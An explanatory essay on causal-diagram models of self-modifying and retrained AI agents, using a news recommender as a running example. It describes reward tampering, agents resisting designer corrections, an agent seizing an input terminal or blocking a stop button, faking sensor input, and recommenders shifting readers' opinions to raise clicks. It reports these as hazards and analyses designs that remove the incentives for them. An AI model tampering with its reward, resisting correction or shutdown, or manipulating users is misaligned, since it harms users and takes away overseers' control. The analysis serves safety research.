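# Static and process-level models of self-modifying AI agents, and what each can show about safety

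## Fixed diagrams and changing agents: the basic concepts

Some AI systems change while people are using them. A developer may retrain a system every few days on data from its own users. An AI agent, a system that chooses actions to pursue an objective, may store notes that shape its later behaviour or edit its own code. These processes are recursive because the output of each step helps produce the next. Anyone who wants to argue that such a system is safe needs a model of it. A static model takes the agent's decision rule and the links between variables as fixed. A process-level model includes the rule by which the agent, its training or its code changes over time. Researchers disagree about how much a static model can establish about a process that keeps changing.

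Suppose a publisher runs a news recommender, a program that picks posts for each reader and records which ones the reader clicks. The posts change the reader's opinions a little, and those opinions affect the next day's clicks. Every Sunday the publisher retrains the program on the week's clicks, and on Monday the new version goes live. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) presents a simpler version of this case, with a single decision and no retraining. In that example, the designers want posts that suit each reader's interests, and they do not want the program to get more clicks by showing readers polarising material until their clicks become easy to predict.

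### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram whose points stand for variables and whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The gas level depends on the gas connection and the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and the state of the meat depends on the flame and on whether the meat is on the grill. The gas level and the igniter are the "parents" of the flame. Each variable with parents also has an equation, such as flame = gas level × igniter, where the gas level runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high) and the igniter is 1 when someone presses it. The graph shows only which variables depend on which, so the equations are needed to calculate by how much.

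An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves every other equation unchanged. Suppose the knob is on high and the meat is cooking to well done. Someone then forces the flame to low, bypassing the gas supply. In the graph, this cuts the arrows that point into the flame. The meat comes out rare, but the knob is still on high, because an intervention only affects variables further along the arrows. By contrast, someone who merely sees a low flame has some reason to think the knob is on low.

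In the recommender's graph, arrows run from posts to clicks, from posts to opinion and from opinion to clicks. Posts therefore affect clicks by two routes, and the designers object to only one of them. Interventions can separate the two. Everitt, Carey and colleagues compute how often a reader would click on the usual posts if they held the opinions that a different set of posts would have produced. Any change in clicks must then have come through opinion.

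### Why the arrows may not form a loop

Most work on causal graphs requires them to be acyclic, meaning that no path along the arrows leads back to where it started. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) explicitly assumes this so that the model yields exactly one probability distribution over its variables. In an acyclic graph, one can calculate the variables in order, each from its parents, and reach a single answer. A loop has no such order because none of its variables can be calculated first.

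When two variables depend on each other, an intervention can leave their equations with no solution or with infinitely many. In an invented example, P is the number of partisan posts a reader sees each day, O is the strength of the reader's partisan opinion, and g measures how closely the recommender follows that opinion. The equations are O = P and P = 1 + gO. If g is one half, they have exactly one solution, P = O = 2. If an intervention sets g to 1, they require P = 1 + P, which is impossible. If it also removes the constant, the equations become O = P and P = O, and P and O can take any value as long as they are equal.

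Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, treat such cases in general. A model with cycles may have no solution, or it may allow several different probability distributions, and an intervention on a model with a unique solution can produce a model without one. Where several distributions are possible, the functional links between variables need no longer match the causal relations. The same work stresses the price of banning loops, since feedback is common in many fields and an acyclic model cannot represent it as a loop. (One trap in the vocabulary: statisticians have long called acyclic equation models "recursive", which is nearly the opposite of a recursive process as defined above.)

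Adding time to the model avoids this difficulty. According to *Causal Structure Learning* (2017), researchers typically interpret equations with cycles as a dynamical system, in which quantities keep updating one another. Suppose that in the invented example today's opinion sets tomorrow's posts, starting from one partisan post a day. With g at one half, the daily number goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and onward toward 2. With g at 1, it goes 1, 2, 3, 4 and keeps rising. So the equations that had no solution describe a process that never settles, which a safety analyst would want to know. Giving each day its own copy of every variable, a step called unrolling, also makes the graph acyclic again.

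### What a static model holds still

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In *Agent Incentives*, the decision variable has no equation until a policy provides one. The diagram then becomes an ordinary causal model, and one can intervene on it as in the grill example.

In *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, Ånestrand (2024) draws the same learning agent in both sorts of model. The agent faces a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which it repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it does not know. The first diagram follows the system through time, with the policy at each step depending on the previous policy, the action just taken and the reward received. The second shows a single decision and a single reward, with an arrow to the policy from the rule that generates rewards. Ånestrand intends the second diagram to describe the system after learning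 has converged. It is much easier to read, but it omits the earlier versions of the agent. For the recommender, whose readers keep changing, convergence is an assumption that needs justification.

How much a static model leaves out also depends on how broadly one defines the policy. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) let a policy take the agent's entire history as its input. Q-learning, a common method in which a program keeps revising its estimates of how good each action is, then counts as following one policy for its whole life, even though its response to a given situation changes as it learns. One could likewise treat the recommender and its Sunday retraining as a single fixed policy that maps all clicks to date onto the next post. This is a legitimate defence of static models, but it changes what counts as evidence,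 because a test of this week's program examines only a small part of that policy, its behaviour after one particular history of clicks.

### Three loops

Calling the recommender "a system with a feedback loop" can mean any of three things, and the differences matter for safety.

The agent and its environment affect each other. Posts shift readers' opinions, which change what they click, and this would happen even if the publisher never retrained the program. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) model this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. In their model, a reader's internal state at each step depends on the previous state and the posts shown, while the policy that picks the posts stays the same. A recommender that optimised long-term engagement drove simulated readers' preferences toward one spot, and a short-sighted recommender did so to a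 lesser degree. On their measure of unwanted influence, the long-term policy scored 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one. The simulation shows that a fixed policy can shift readers' preferences, but it doesn't establish how much this happens with real readers. The paper notes that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

Retraining is a separate loop, in which the agent learns. Monday's program differs from last week's because it was retrained on clicks that last week's program helped to produce. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this loop from the one through opinion. It borrows control theory's distinction between an open-loop system, whose output never returns as input, and a closed-loop system, whose output does. It then sorts feedback in automated decision-making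 by the part of the system that the decision affects: who turns up, what those people are like, which features the system measures, what outcome follows, or the trained model itself. A change in readers' opinions is a change in what people are like, while the Sunday retraining changes the trained model.

Pagan and colleagues' definition is stricter than everyday usage. Retraining closes a loop only when the system's decisions influence which data arrive. A lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan, and the recommender learns about clicks only on posts that it showed. If new data arrived regardless of the decisions, Pagan and colleagues would call this an open-loop system with memory. The publisher could move closer to an open loop by retraining only on posts chosen by lottery. Some influence would remain, because earlier posts would have helped form the opinions of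 the readers who click.

The remaining loop changes how the agent learns. Weekly retraining runs the same learning procedure every Sunday on new data, but the publisher could add an automatic tuner that compares several copies of the recommender and adjusts how they learn. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) simulated this with 20 small recommenders. At regular intervals, the tuner replaced the worst fifth with copies drawn from the best fifth and randomly changed the copies' learning settings. The objective, accuracy in predicting clicks, stayed the same. The tuned recommenders became accurate sooner, and they also changed both the mix of readers and the readers' interests faster than recommenders without the tuner. The simulation was designed to allow such shifts, and the extra shift appeared only in recommenders above 60 per cent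 accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that this loop can matter even when the objective is fixed, but it gives no estimate for a real news site. The tuner also copied the recommenders' learned parameters along with their settings, so the result does not isolate the effect of changing the learning rule.

### Self-modification and successors

In the tuner's case an outside procedure changes the agent, whereas in self-modification the agent changes its own code, goals, memory or learning rule. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalise self-modification of policies and goals. In their model of policy change, every action has two components, an ordinary action in the world and a choice of the policy that will select the next action. An agent that always chooses its current policy is non-modifying. Their example of an agent explicitly allowed to choose a different one is the Gödel machine, a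 design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that may rewrite any part of its own source code once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. The Q-learner does not self-modify in this framework, because it learns by following a policy that it never replaces.

An agent's successor is either the changed version of that agent or a new agent it builds. Next Monday's recommender is a successor of today's, whoever made the change, but who controls the change varies. The publisher can inspect a retrained recommender and refuse to release it. If the program can alter its own learning rule while running, that check exists only if someone has built it in and the program cannot remove it.

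### Two shapes of safety claim

A safety claim about the recommender can be that one version behaves safely on particular inputs (a version claim) or that every version its training process produces behaves safely (a process claim). Tests before release support the version claim, but developers often need the process claim because they intend to keep retraining.

Getting from one to the other requires an additional premise. If v is a version, d is the data it generates and F is the rule that turns both into a successor, then the next version is F(v, d). The premise is that whenever v behaves safely on the inputs it meets, F(v, d) behaves safely on the inputs the successor will meet, for any data d that v could generate. If the first version is also safe, the process claim follows by mathematical induction, because each safe version produces a safe successor. Safety is then an invariant of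 the process, meaning a property that holds at the start and that every permitted change preserves.

Testing single versions does not show that a property is an invariant, meaning that retraining preserves it. Suppose the publisher counts a version as safe if at most 30 per cent of its posts are partisan. The first version shows 20 per cent, and each retraining adds two points because partisan posts attract clicks. The first six versions pass, and the seventh, at 32 per cent, fails. The six tests were correct, but retraining does not preserve the property they checked. The publisher could make it an invariant by placing a fixed filter after the recommender to cap partisan posts at 30 per cent. This would work as long as neither retraining nor the program itself could change the filter.

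Each loop can undermine the premise at a different point. When the world acts back on the agent, the inputs drift away from those the publisher tested, even if the program stays the same. Learning replaces v. A change in how the agent learns replaces F, so a proof about the old F no longer applies. One can repair the argument by counting the learning rule as part of the version and looking for a higher rule that governs how learning rules change, but then the agent must remain safe under every learning rule that the higher rule allows.

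The gap between the two claims has already appeared in research on fairness. Pagan and colleagues report that corrections for bias that succeed in the short term often do less well after several rounds of decisions, apparently because their designers assumed that the system would stay the same. They also find that feedback can reduce bias as well as reinforce it. A missing premise therefore means that the tests so far have not settled whether a process will become unsafe.

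Researchers have defended four views on what can fill the gap. One group judges an agent from a fixed causal influence diagram, an acyclic causal graph with marked decision and utility nodes. A second writes the loop out over time. A third puts the learning process itself in the model, using mechanism nodes that each stand for the rule producing a variable. A fourth holds that no check in advance can cover every successor. The groups disagree on four questions: whether the diagram or the learning algorithm determines what a system pursues, whether a safety guarantee survives self-modification, whether recursive oversight (supervising an AI system with the help of earlier or smaller copies of AI systems) stays safe if each step is safe, and whether tests of a fixed version predict how the running system will behave.

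## The case for judging an agent from a fixed diagram

Developers usually know what they will reward a system for, and much of what it can affect, before they know how it will behave. The case for static analysis is that this knowledge can be enough to rule out a dangerous incentive. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a chess player, who often has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen. An observer can predict this, though imperfectly, from just the rules of the game and the goal, without knowing how the player works inside. The player can be a person or a program, provided it is "smart enough" to do what helps it win.

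### Chance, decision and utility nodes

A causal influence diagram is an acyclic causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent the quantities it tries to maximise, and chance nodes represent all other variables. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses. All other arrows represent causal influence, as in any causal graph. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes.

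Analysts traditionally drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to predict what a trained system will do. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) draws one for a language-model coding agent that has received a script. The agent decides whether to run or reject the script, and the decision affects both its helpfulness and its safety.

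Many models with different probabilities fit the same graph, because a graph leaves out the numbers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) points out that different training methods can give different graphs, so a developer can compare designs on paper and discard those with a bad incentive.

### Three incentives and their graphical tests

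A variable has value of information if the agent could expect more utility by observing it before deciding. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues use the example of a program that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the program cannot measure. It receives a step count, which depends on activity, and an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone. Knowing the activity would help the program, and the step count helps as a substitute. The distance estimate adds nothing once the program has the step count.

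To test a variable X, one adds an arrow from X to the decision and treats the decision and all its other observations as known. X can have value of information exactly when information can still flow from X to a utility node that the decision affects. Information flows both ways along arrows, since wet ground is evidence of rain just as rain is evidence of wet ground. A known variable blocks the flow if it is in the middle of a chain or is a common cause. A common effect blocks the flow unless its value, or the value of something downstream of it, is known. When every path between two variables is blocked, they are called d-separated. The test excludes variables downstream of the decision, because the added arrow would create a loop.

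A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy reacts to changes in it. An analyst can test for one by deleting every arrow into the decision from an observation without value of information, then looking for a directed path from the variable to the decision. *Agent Incentives* gives the hypothetical example of a university program that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the student's education and therefore the grade, but gender has no effect on education or grades. The test deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction, but the path from race through high school remains. The program may therefore have an incentive to treat applicants differently by race, even though it never sees their race. Withholding the high school would remove that incentive. Designers sometimes want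 a response incentive, for instance when an agent should respond to a shutdown button.

The third concept is the instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive for a variable X only if it would gain from controlling X and can also influence X. Earlier work considered only the gain, which Carey, Langlois and colleagues thought too broad. A chess program, for example, would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the definition by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other through every other route. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility.

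In symbols, let o be what the agent observes and d an alternative decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Here U(X_d) is the utility when X takes the value it would have had under d, while the agent's actual decision stays in place everywhere else. The graphical test is much simpler than this definition, since it only involves looking for a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

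### What "sound and complete" means

Everitt and colleagues prove that all three tests are sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision. Soundness means that if a test is negative, no model with that graph contains the incentive, whatever its numbers. Completeness means that if a test is positive, at least one model with that graph contains it. So no test that uses only the graph can be better.

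The short proof for control incentives starts with graphs in which no directed path runs from the decision through X to utility. In such a graph, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change utility, so giving X the value it would have had under another decision leaves utility unchanged. To show completeness, the proof takes any graph with such a path and builds a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before, and utility equals the last copy. The only optimal decision is 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under decision 0, utility drops from 1 to 0.

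A negative result therefore guarantees that the incentive is absent, but a positive result means only that it may be present. Carey (2024) notes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that nobody has yet established how often the incentive is present when the graph allows it.

The guarantees also differ in strength. Without a path through X, no policy can affect utility by way of X. The absence of a response incentive means only that at least one optimal policy ignores the variable. The grade predictor has no incentive to use gender, but it receives gender as an input and could still use it to choose between two equally good predictions. A university that wants to rule this out also has to withhold gender from the predictor.

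### The recommender as a one-step diagram

Suppose the news recommender makes a single choice of posts for one reader, based on a model of the reader's original opinions. Clicks are the utility node, and posts affect them both directly and by influencing the reader's opinions. The influenced opinions are the only node between the decision and utility on a directed path (posts → influenced opinions → clicks), so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on them. The original opinions carry no such incentive because, although the recommender would gain from controlling them, no directed path leads to them from its decision.

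To illustrate the incentive, suppose a moderate reader clicks on 40 per cent of varied posts and 30 per cent of polarising ones. Polarising posts make the reader agitated, and an agitated reader clicks on 60 per cent of them. A recommender rewarded for clicks will therefore choose polarising posts. If the posts stayed polarising but the reader kept the opinions that varied posts would have left, the click rate would be 30 per cent, so half of the recommender's clicks come from having changed the reader.

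Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separate model predicts how often the reader would click on each post if they still held their original opinions. The diagram still includes influenced opinions, but no arrow leads from them to utility, so the control incentive disappears. In the example, the recommender now compares predicted click rates of 40 and 30 per cent and picks varied posts. It still has an incentive to choose posts that suit the reader. With this change, the publisher gets a real click rate of 40 per cent instead of 60.

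The repair works only if the predictor describes the unchanged reader. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the publisher offered it on its own, so that the prediction excludes the effect of earlier posts. *Discovering Agents* (2022) objects that developers commonly train such models on past user data. The predictor would then be different if readers reacted differently to posts, and the original diagram cannot show this dependence. The paper concludes that the graphical tests are reliable only when the rules that produce the non-decision variables do not depend on other rules in the system.

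Carey's thesis instead defines the reward as the clicks the reader would give after seeing inert posts that change no opinions. This reward is closer to what the designers want, but nobody can observe it because the reader did not see inert posts. Carey cites work by Carroll and colleagues on preference shifts, which sets out assumptions that let one infer these hypothetical clicks from longer records of a reader's behaviour.

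*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) extends the idea to any "delicate" variable that an agent should not use as a means to an end. In its simplest test, a person stands on a short path, and the agent can either take a long path for a small reward or push the person into a river and take the short path. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person, while an agent trained as if its actions could not move the person always takes the long path when the person is in the way. If the person has gone into the river for some other reason, this second agent takes the short path, so it still responds to its surroundings.

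All these designs may hide an incentive without removing it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes removing an incentive, for instance by restricting what the system can affect, from hiding it, for instance by optimising with a causal model that wrongly omits the system's effect on the user. Rewarding predicted clicks is closer to hiding, because the posts can still change the reader but the recommender's calculations leave that out.

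### Wentworth's argument for starting with one decision

A one-step diagram leaves out how the recommender came about and what it will become. John Wentworth defended this kind of omission in an online exchange with Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of agency. They were debating whether a theory of agents should begin with a system that takes in information and acts once, or with one that keeps improving. They were not discussing influence diagrams in particular.

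Wentworth agreed that the theory will eventually have to cover agents that persist and learn, and he accepted most of Demski's reasons for this. But he favored understanding one-shot agency first, then studying dynamic agency as a process that produces a sequence of effective one-shot agents. He thought this would be so much easier than tackling dynamic agency directly that he did not expect anyone to make significant progress on it any other way.

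His example was a cat. A full causal explanation of why a cat pursues goals has to include evolution. Yet long before people understood evolution, they saw that cats seek goals and had some idea of what cats want and what they can and cannot learn. A theory of endless improvement also fits a cat poorly, since a cat learns only a little and eventually dies.

Wentworth also argued that a theory of dynamic agency needs the one-shot theory to define its subject, because one can't ask which processes produce agents without being able to say what an agent is. He applied this to machine learning, where he cared about the training process mainly for what it reveals about the resulting systems. Demski replied that an agent with limited computing power cannot expect to get any single decision right, so a theory can only judge how the agent updates.

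Wentworth's position is plausible as research advice, and Demski granted that static questions are often easier to explore first. But the position gives less support to a safety claim about a changing system. People could learn what cats want because cats evolve so slowly that this year's cats want much the same things as last century's. The publisher's recommender is retrained every Monday, so what someone learns about one version goes out of date as fast as retraining changes the system.

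### What the method assumes

The graphical tests assume an optimal agent, but a real recommender may never discover that agitated readers click more. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) finds a control incentive on users' preferences in the diagram of a media recommender, but treats this as necessary but not sufficient for tampering. Whether the trained program manipulates anyone depends on the policy it has learned. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the approach "descriptive" and contrasts it with installing an incentive in a running agent and measuring whether its behaviour changes. The optimality assumption can also fail in a more worrying way, since Everitt, Fox and colleagues report that some learners act as if they had a control incentive that their diagram lacks.

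The analyst must also know the links. Carey gives a small example in which one arrow changes the agent's incentives. A decision D is 0 or 1, and W always equals D. Utility is W + D in one version of the world and 2D in the other, where W has no effect. Only the first version has a control incentive on W, but both produce the same data under every policy, so someone would have to set W independently of D to tell them apart. A publisher that has only logs of posts and clicks faces a similar problem with readers' opinions.

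Everitt and colleagues reply that designers often know the relevant links because they chose them. Designers do choose the arrows into the decision and into the reward, but the arrow from posts to opinions depends on the readers. The safest repairs therefore cut a link the designer controls. The predicted-click reward does this by removing the arrow from influenced opinions to utility, so the publisher does not need to know how strongly posts influence readers.

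Carey counts only a limited number of attempts to turn incentive concepts into working specifications. One reason, he says, is that most leading AI systems do not use explicit causal models, so a designer cannot simply instruct them to ignore one effect. Researchers use these diagrams much more widely in theoretical work. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists work on reward tampering, honesty, deception and manipulation, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states its problem in terms of these diagrams.

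Finally, the method assumes one fixed structure. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams "struggle to express dynamically changing causal relationships". Carey adds that some situations may not fit any fixed graph and may call for a probability tree, a branching diagram of possible sequences of events. A recommender that edits its own code could give itself a new data source, which would add an arrow into the decision, or change its reward, which would redirect the arrows into utility.

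### Which safety claims survive

Within these limits, a fixed diagram can be used to judge a changing system, because a sound negative result covers every model that fits the graph. Weekly retraining may change how the recommender picks posts, and readers may become easier or harder to influence, but these changes affect the numbers in the model and leave the graph the same. As long as no change creates a path from posts through opinions to the reward, the control incentive is absent from every version, and the publisher does not have to test each one for it. The premise needed for mathematical induction is then that no permitted update adds such a path. The publisher can often check this by looking at the inputs, rewards and training data it allows.

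The premise can fail for the predicted-click reward. Suppose the publisher also retrains the click predictor every Sunday, using clicks from readers whose opinions have already shifted. A recommender rewarded only for this week's predicted clicks still gains nothing by changing opinions. But if its reward is the total over several weeks, there is a new path from this week's posts to its reward. The posts change readers' opinions and therefore their actual clicks, and the predictor trained on those clicks determines next week's reward. The publisher could restore the original claim by freezing the predictor or limiting the reward to one week.

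Some negative results also hold for agents that make several decisions. Carey shows that one can test each decision in turn, treating the others as chance nodes. If the graphical test rules out a response or control incentive, no choice of policy at the other decisions can create it. Positive results are harder to establish. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives the first complete test for several decisions, but only for value of information and only where the agent remembers enough of its past. The paper leaves complete tests for response and control incentives to future work.

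A fixed diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, because the tests applied to it determine only whether the incentive can exist. Two recommenders can have the same diagram even if agitating readers raises one's clicks by a fraction of a per cent and doubles the other's. A comparison between two designs is sound when only one of their diagrams admits the incentive. If both do, the publisher has to measure how strong the incentive is in each design.

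Opinions can still change when the recommender has no incentive to control them. If the moderate reader in the example clicked on 45 per cent of polarising posts and 40 per cent of varied ones, the repaired recommender would choose the polarising posts. The reader would become agitated, though the recommender gains nothing from the agitation. Carey calls the tendency to cause such effects, whether as a means or a by-product, an impact incentive. The graph rules out an impact incentive on a variable only if the decision cannot affect that variable or cannot affect any utility node. A publisher that cares about opinions as such could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever they drift from a baseline. That penalty would put opinions back on a path to utility, so the recommender would again have an incentive to control them, this time to keep them from changing.

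## The case for writing the loop out over time

A diagram of a single decision leaves out its later consequences. For the news recommender, these include the reader's opinions next week and the program that Sunday's retraining will produce. Unrolling the diagram gives each time step its own copy of every variable. This adds the later consequences and turns the feedback loop between posts and opinions into a chain that runs forward in time.

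The argument for unrolling is that any process of learning or self-modification happens in time, so an acyclic model can represent it. Causes never come after their effects, so no arrow points to an earlier copy of a variable. If two variables seem to affect each other within one step, the modeller can shorten the step until one comes before the other. The modeller also keeps the useful properties of acyclic graphs, including a single solution under every intervention and the graphical tests for incentives. The modeller can also intervene at a particular time, for example by skipping the second retraining.

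Modeling a loop over time does not require drawing every step. A dynamic Bayesian network consists of a graph for the first step and a template that shows how each later step depends on the one before. Repeating the template gives a graph of any length. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* does this for decisions by mapping the variables at the end of one period to those at the start of the next. In its simplest example, whatever a consumer does not spend becomes, with interest, next period's wealth. In a second version, the consumer gets used to spending, so the same amount brings less satisfaction next time. The model then has to carry forward past spending as well as wealth, and the quality of any unrolled model likewise depends on correctly listing what each step passes to the next.

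### Three weeks of the recommender

Suppose each week has four variables: the program, the reader's opinions on Monday, the posts and the clicks. The program picks the posts, and the clicks depend on the posts and the opinions. The posts and opinions also determine the next Monday's opinions, and the program and clicks determine the next Monday's program. Three weeks give twelve variables with no loop among them.

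Within the first week, the only path from posts to clicks is the direct arrow, because opinions in this version don't change until the following Monday. An analyst who drew that week alone would find no control incentive on opinions. But two paths lead from the first week's posts to the second week's clicks, one through opinions and one through the retrained program. Five lead to the third week's clicks. On one of them, the first week's clicks shape the second program, whose posts shift the reader's opinions by the third week. A recommender could therefore gain by influencing its own successor. If the publisher skips both retrainings, only the path through opinions alone remains.

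These paths matter to the recommender only if later clicks count toward its reward. Suppose the moderate reader from the earlier example takes a week to become agitated. A recommender rewarded only for the first week's clicks picks varied posts, because the reader clicks on 40 per cent of those and 30 per cent of polarising ones. Over three weeks, the reader clicks on 30, 60 and then 60 per cent of polarising posts, an average of 50, so a recommender rewarded for all three weeks' clicks picks those.

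### When the reward function is a variable

The most detailed use of unrolled diagrams in AI safety concerns agents that can change what earns them reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn to choose actions that maximise a reward. They distinguish the intended reward function, which captures what the designers want, from the implemented one, typically a program on a nearby computer. Users may correct the implemented function over time, and the agent may alter it too, so it gets a copy for every step. If S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t is the implemented reward function, the agent receives

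R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t).

The agent's first action can raise later rewards by changing the world, as the designers want, or by changing the reward function (A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2). Because of the second path, an ordinary reward-maximising agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with that function.

In their example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One parameter sets the reward for each rock and another sets the reward for each diamond, and each parameter is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks instead. If the agent passes a square where the user stands, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also flip either parameter by stepping on a particular square. An optimal ordinary agent sets both to +1 and delivers every rock and diamond it can find.

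Nothing in the grid itself marks this as cheating. Everitt and colleagues define tampering relative to the designers' assumptions, which here are that the agent neither walks around the user nor visits the parameter squares. So the analyst has to decide which part of the world counts as the reward function before the diagram can help.

#### Scoring the future by today's reward function

One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, is to have the agent judge simulated futures by its current reward function. At time k, the agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future times t, whereas an ordinary agent would maximise the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t). The agent cannot influence Θ_k, because it was set before the agent acted, and changing Θ_{k+1} no longer raises the score of any given state. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly concludes that an agent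 will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when it strictly gains by its present one.

This still leaves open how the agent predicts its own later behaviour. Its reward function may change, so it might push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then push them out again. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency and compare two ways of planning for it.

An agent that takes the change into account treats its later selves as separate agents with goals of their own. Its diagram has a path A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 that continues to the reward calculated with Θ_1. The agent can therefore gain by keeping Θ_2 the same as Θ_1. On the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

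If an agent ignores the change to its reward function, it plans as if it will choose all later actions by today's reward function. No path then leads from Θ_2 to its score, so it gains nothing by protecting or altering the reward function. It does not avoid the user, who corrects the settings, and it gathers diamonds from then on.

An agent with foresight has a reason to protect its reward function from accidents, but also from its designers' corrections. Without foresight, the agent accepts corrections but has no reason to avoid accidents. Everitt, Filan and colleagues had already found that an agent that ignores the effects of self-modification is indifferent to it and may damage its own program.

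The results also depend on which arrows the diagram leaves out. For both designs, the reward function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It isn't private if other people or programs can read it, since the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Rewards must also depend on the state of the world and not on later reward functions. For the agent with foresight, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues admit that real systems may not fully meet these conditions, and say the conditions would be easy to miss without a causal diagram.

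#### Learning the reward, and faking its input

An agent can also plan for corrections without resisting them. In what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown, and the user's corrections as evidence about that function. It cannot change the intended function, but it may seek better evidence, and could even interrogate the user by force to get it. Because nobody observes the intended reward directly, the designers must specify how feedback relates to what the user wants. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction.

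Another design uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent can learn to predict this function from users' updates, so the designers don't have to model user feedback by hand. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

None of this stops an agent from feeding false information to an intact reward function. In a second grid world, the agent can cover its camera's view with fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues suggest computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world rather than from its latest camera image. An agent that predicts its observations well has to keep track of where the real diamonds are, even while fakes cover the view. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs and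 the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

Agents built to these designs lack certain instrumental goals, however capable they become, but the designs do not supply a good reward function. The grid-world agent without foresight, for example, gathers diamonds only because a user is there to correct it.

### Planning in a world that is wrong on purpose

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, draws two unrolled diagrams for each agent. One shows the learning world, where the agent acts and collects observations. The other shows the planning world, a model that the agent builds from those observations at every step. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and then performs it in the learning world. An ordinary planner makes its model as accurate as it can, but Holtman's designs deliberately make the model inaccurate in certain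 places.

One of his agents has an input terminal through which people can send it a better reward function while it runs. Suppose the current function gives one point per paperclip. The agent can spend the next step making 10 paperclips, or it can enter a function that gives 10^10000 points whatever happens. If its planning world is accurate, it predicts that entering the new function will earn nothing now and an enormous reward one step later, so it takes over the terminal. It would try this even with only a 1 per cent chance of winning a fight with the people around it.

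In the safer version, Holtman reroutes the arrows in the planning world so that all future rewards depend on the terminal's present signal. The agent would now lose 10 paperclips by entering the new function and gain nothing. The real terminal still works, because the agent rebuilds its planning world at every step from the signal it receives then. Everitt and colleagues' design that ignores future changes has the same effect, but Holtman's two diagrams show explicitly that the agent plans with a false model.

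The same method yields a stop button. In the learning world, the agent does nothing once someone has pressed the button. In the planning world, the button has no effect on what the agent can do, so the agent has no direct incentive to guard it. Holtman argues that only the planner inside the planning world maximises paperclips, and nothing there depends on the button. On this argument, anyone who expects an intelligent agent to disable the button because it reduces the agent's reward is confusing the two worlds. The argument is a good one for a machine that really computes its actions this way.

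The agent can still have indirect incentives to interfere with the terminal. It is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but the terminal's metal belongs to the rest of the planning world and could be made into paperclips. Holtman's precaution is to put the terminal far from the factory and provide scrap metal that is easier to obtain near the factory. The agent might also block the button so that it can threaten people more effectively into making paperclips. A diagram of the real world generally doesn't show the agent's indifference, because the terminal does affect what happens later in that world. To detect the indifference, an outside analyst needs to know how the agent plans.

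### From three weeks to every week

A three-week diagram shows only the first three weeks of the loop. Everitt and colleagues likewise draw three steps, from a finite but possibly very large number. Proving a claim about every later step requires induction.

For claims about paths, the induction is easy if every step repeats the same template. If a path passes through two copies of the same variable, we can cut out the stretch between them and shift the rest earlier. So if the template has n variables and its arrows span at most one step, a diagram with n + 1 steps contains every kind of connection that will appear in a longer one. The publisher can therefore check this fairly short diagram, and if it has no path from opinions to the reward, no longer diagram will have one either.

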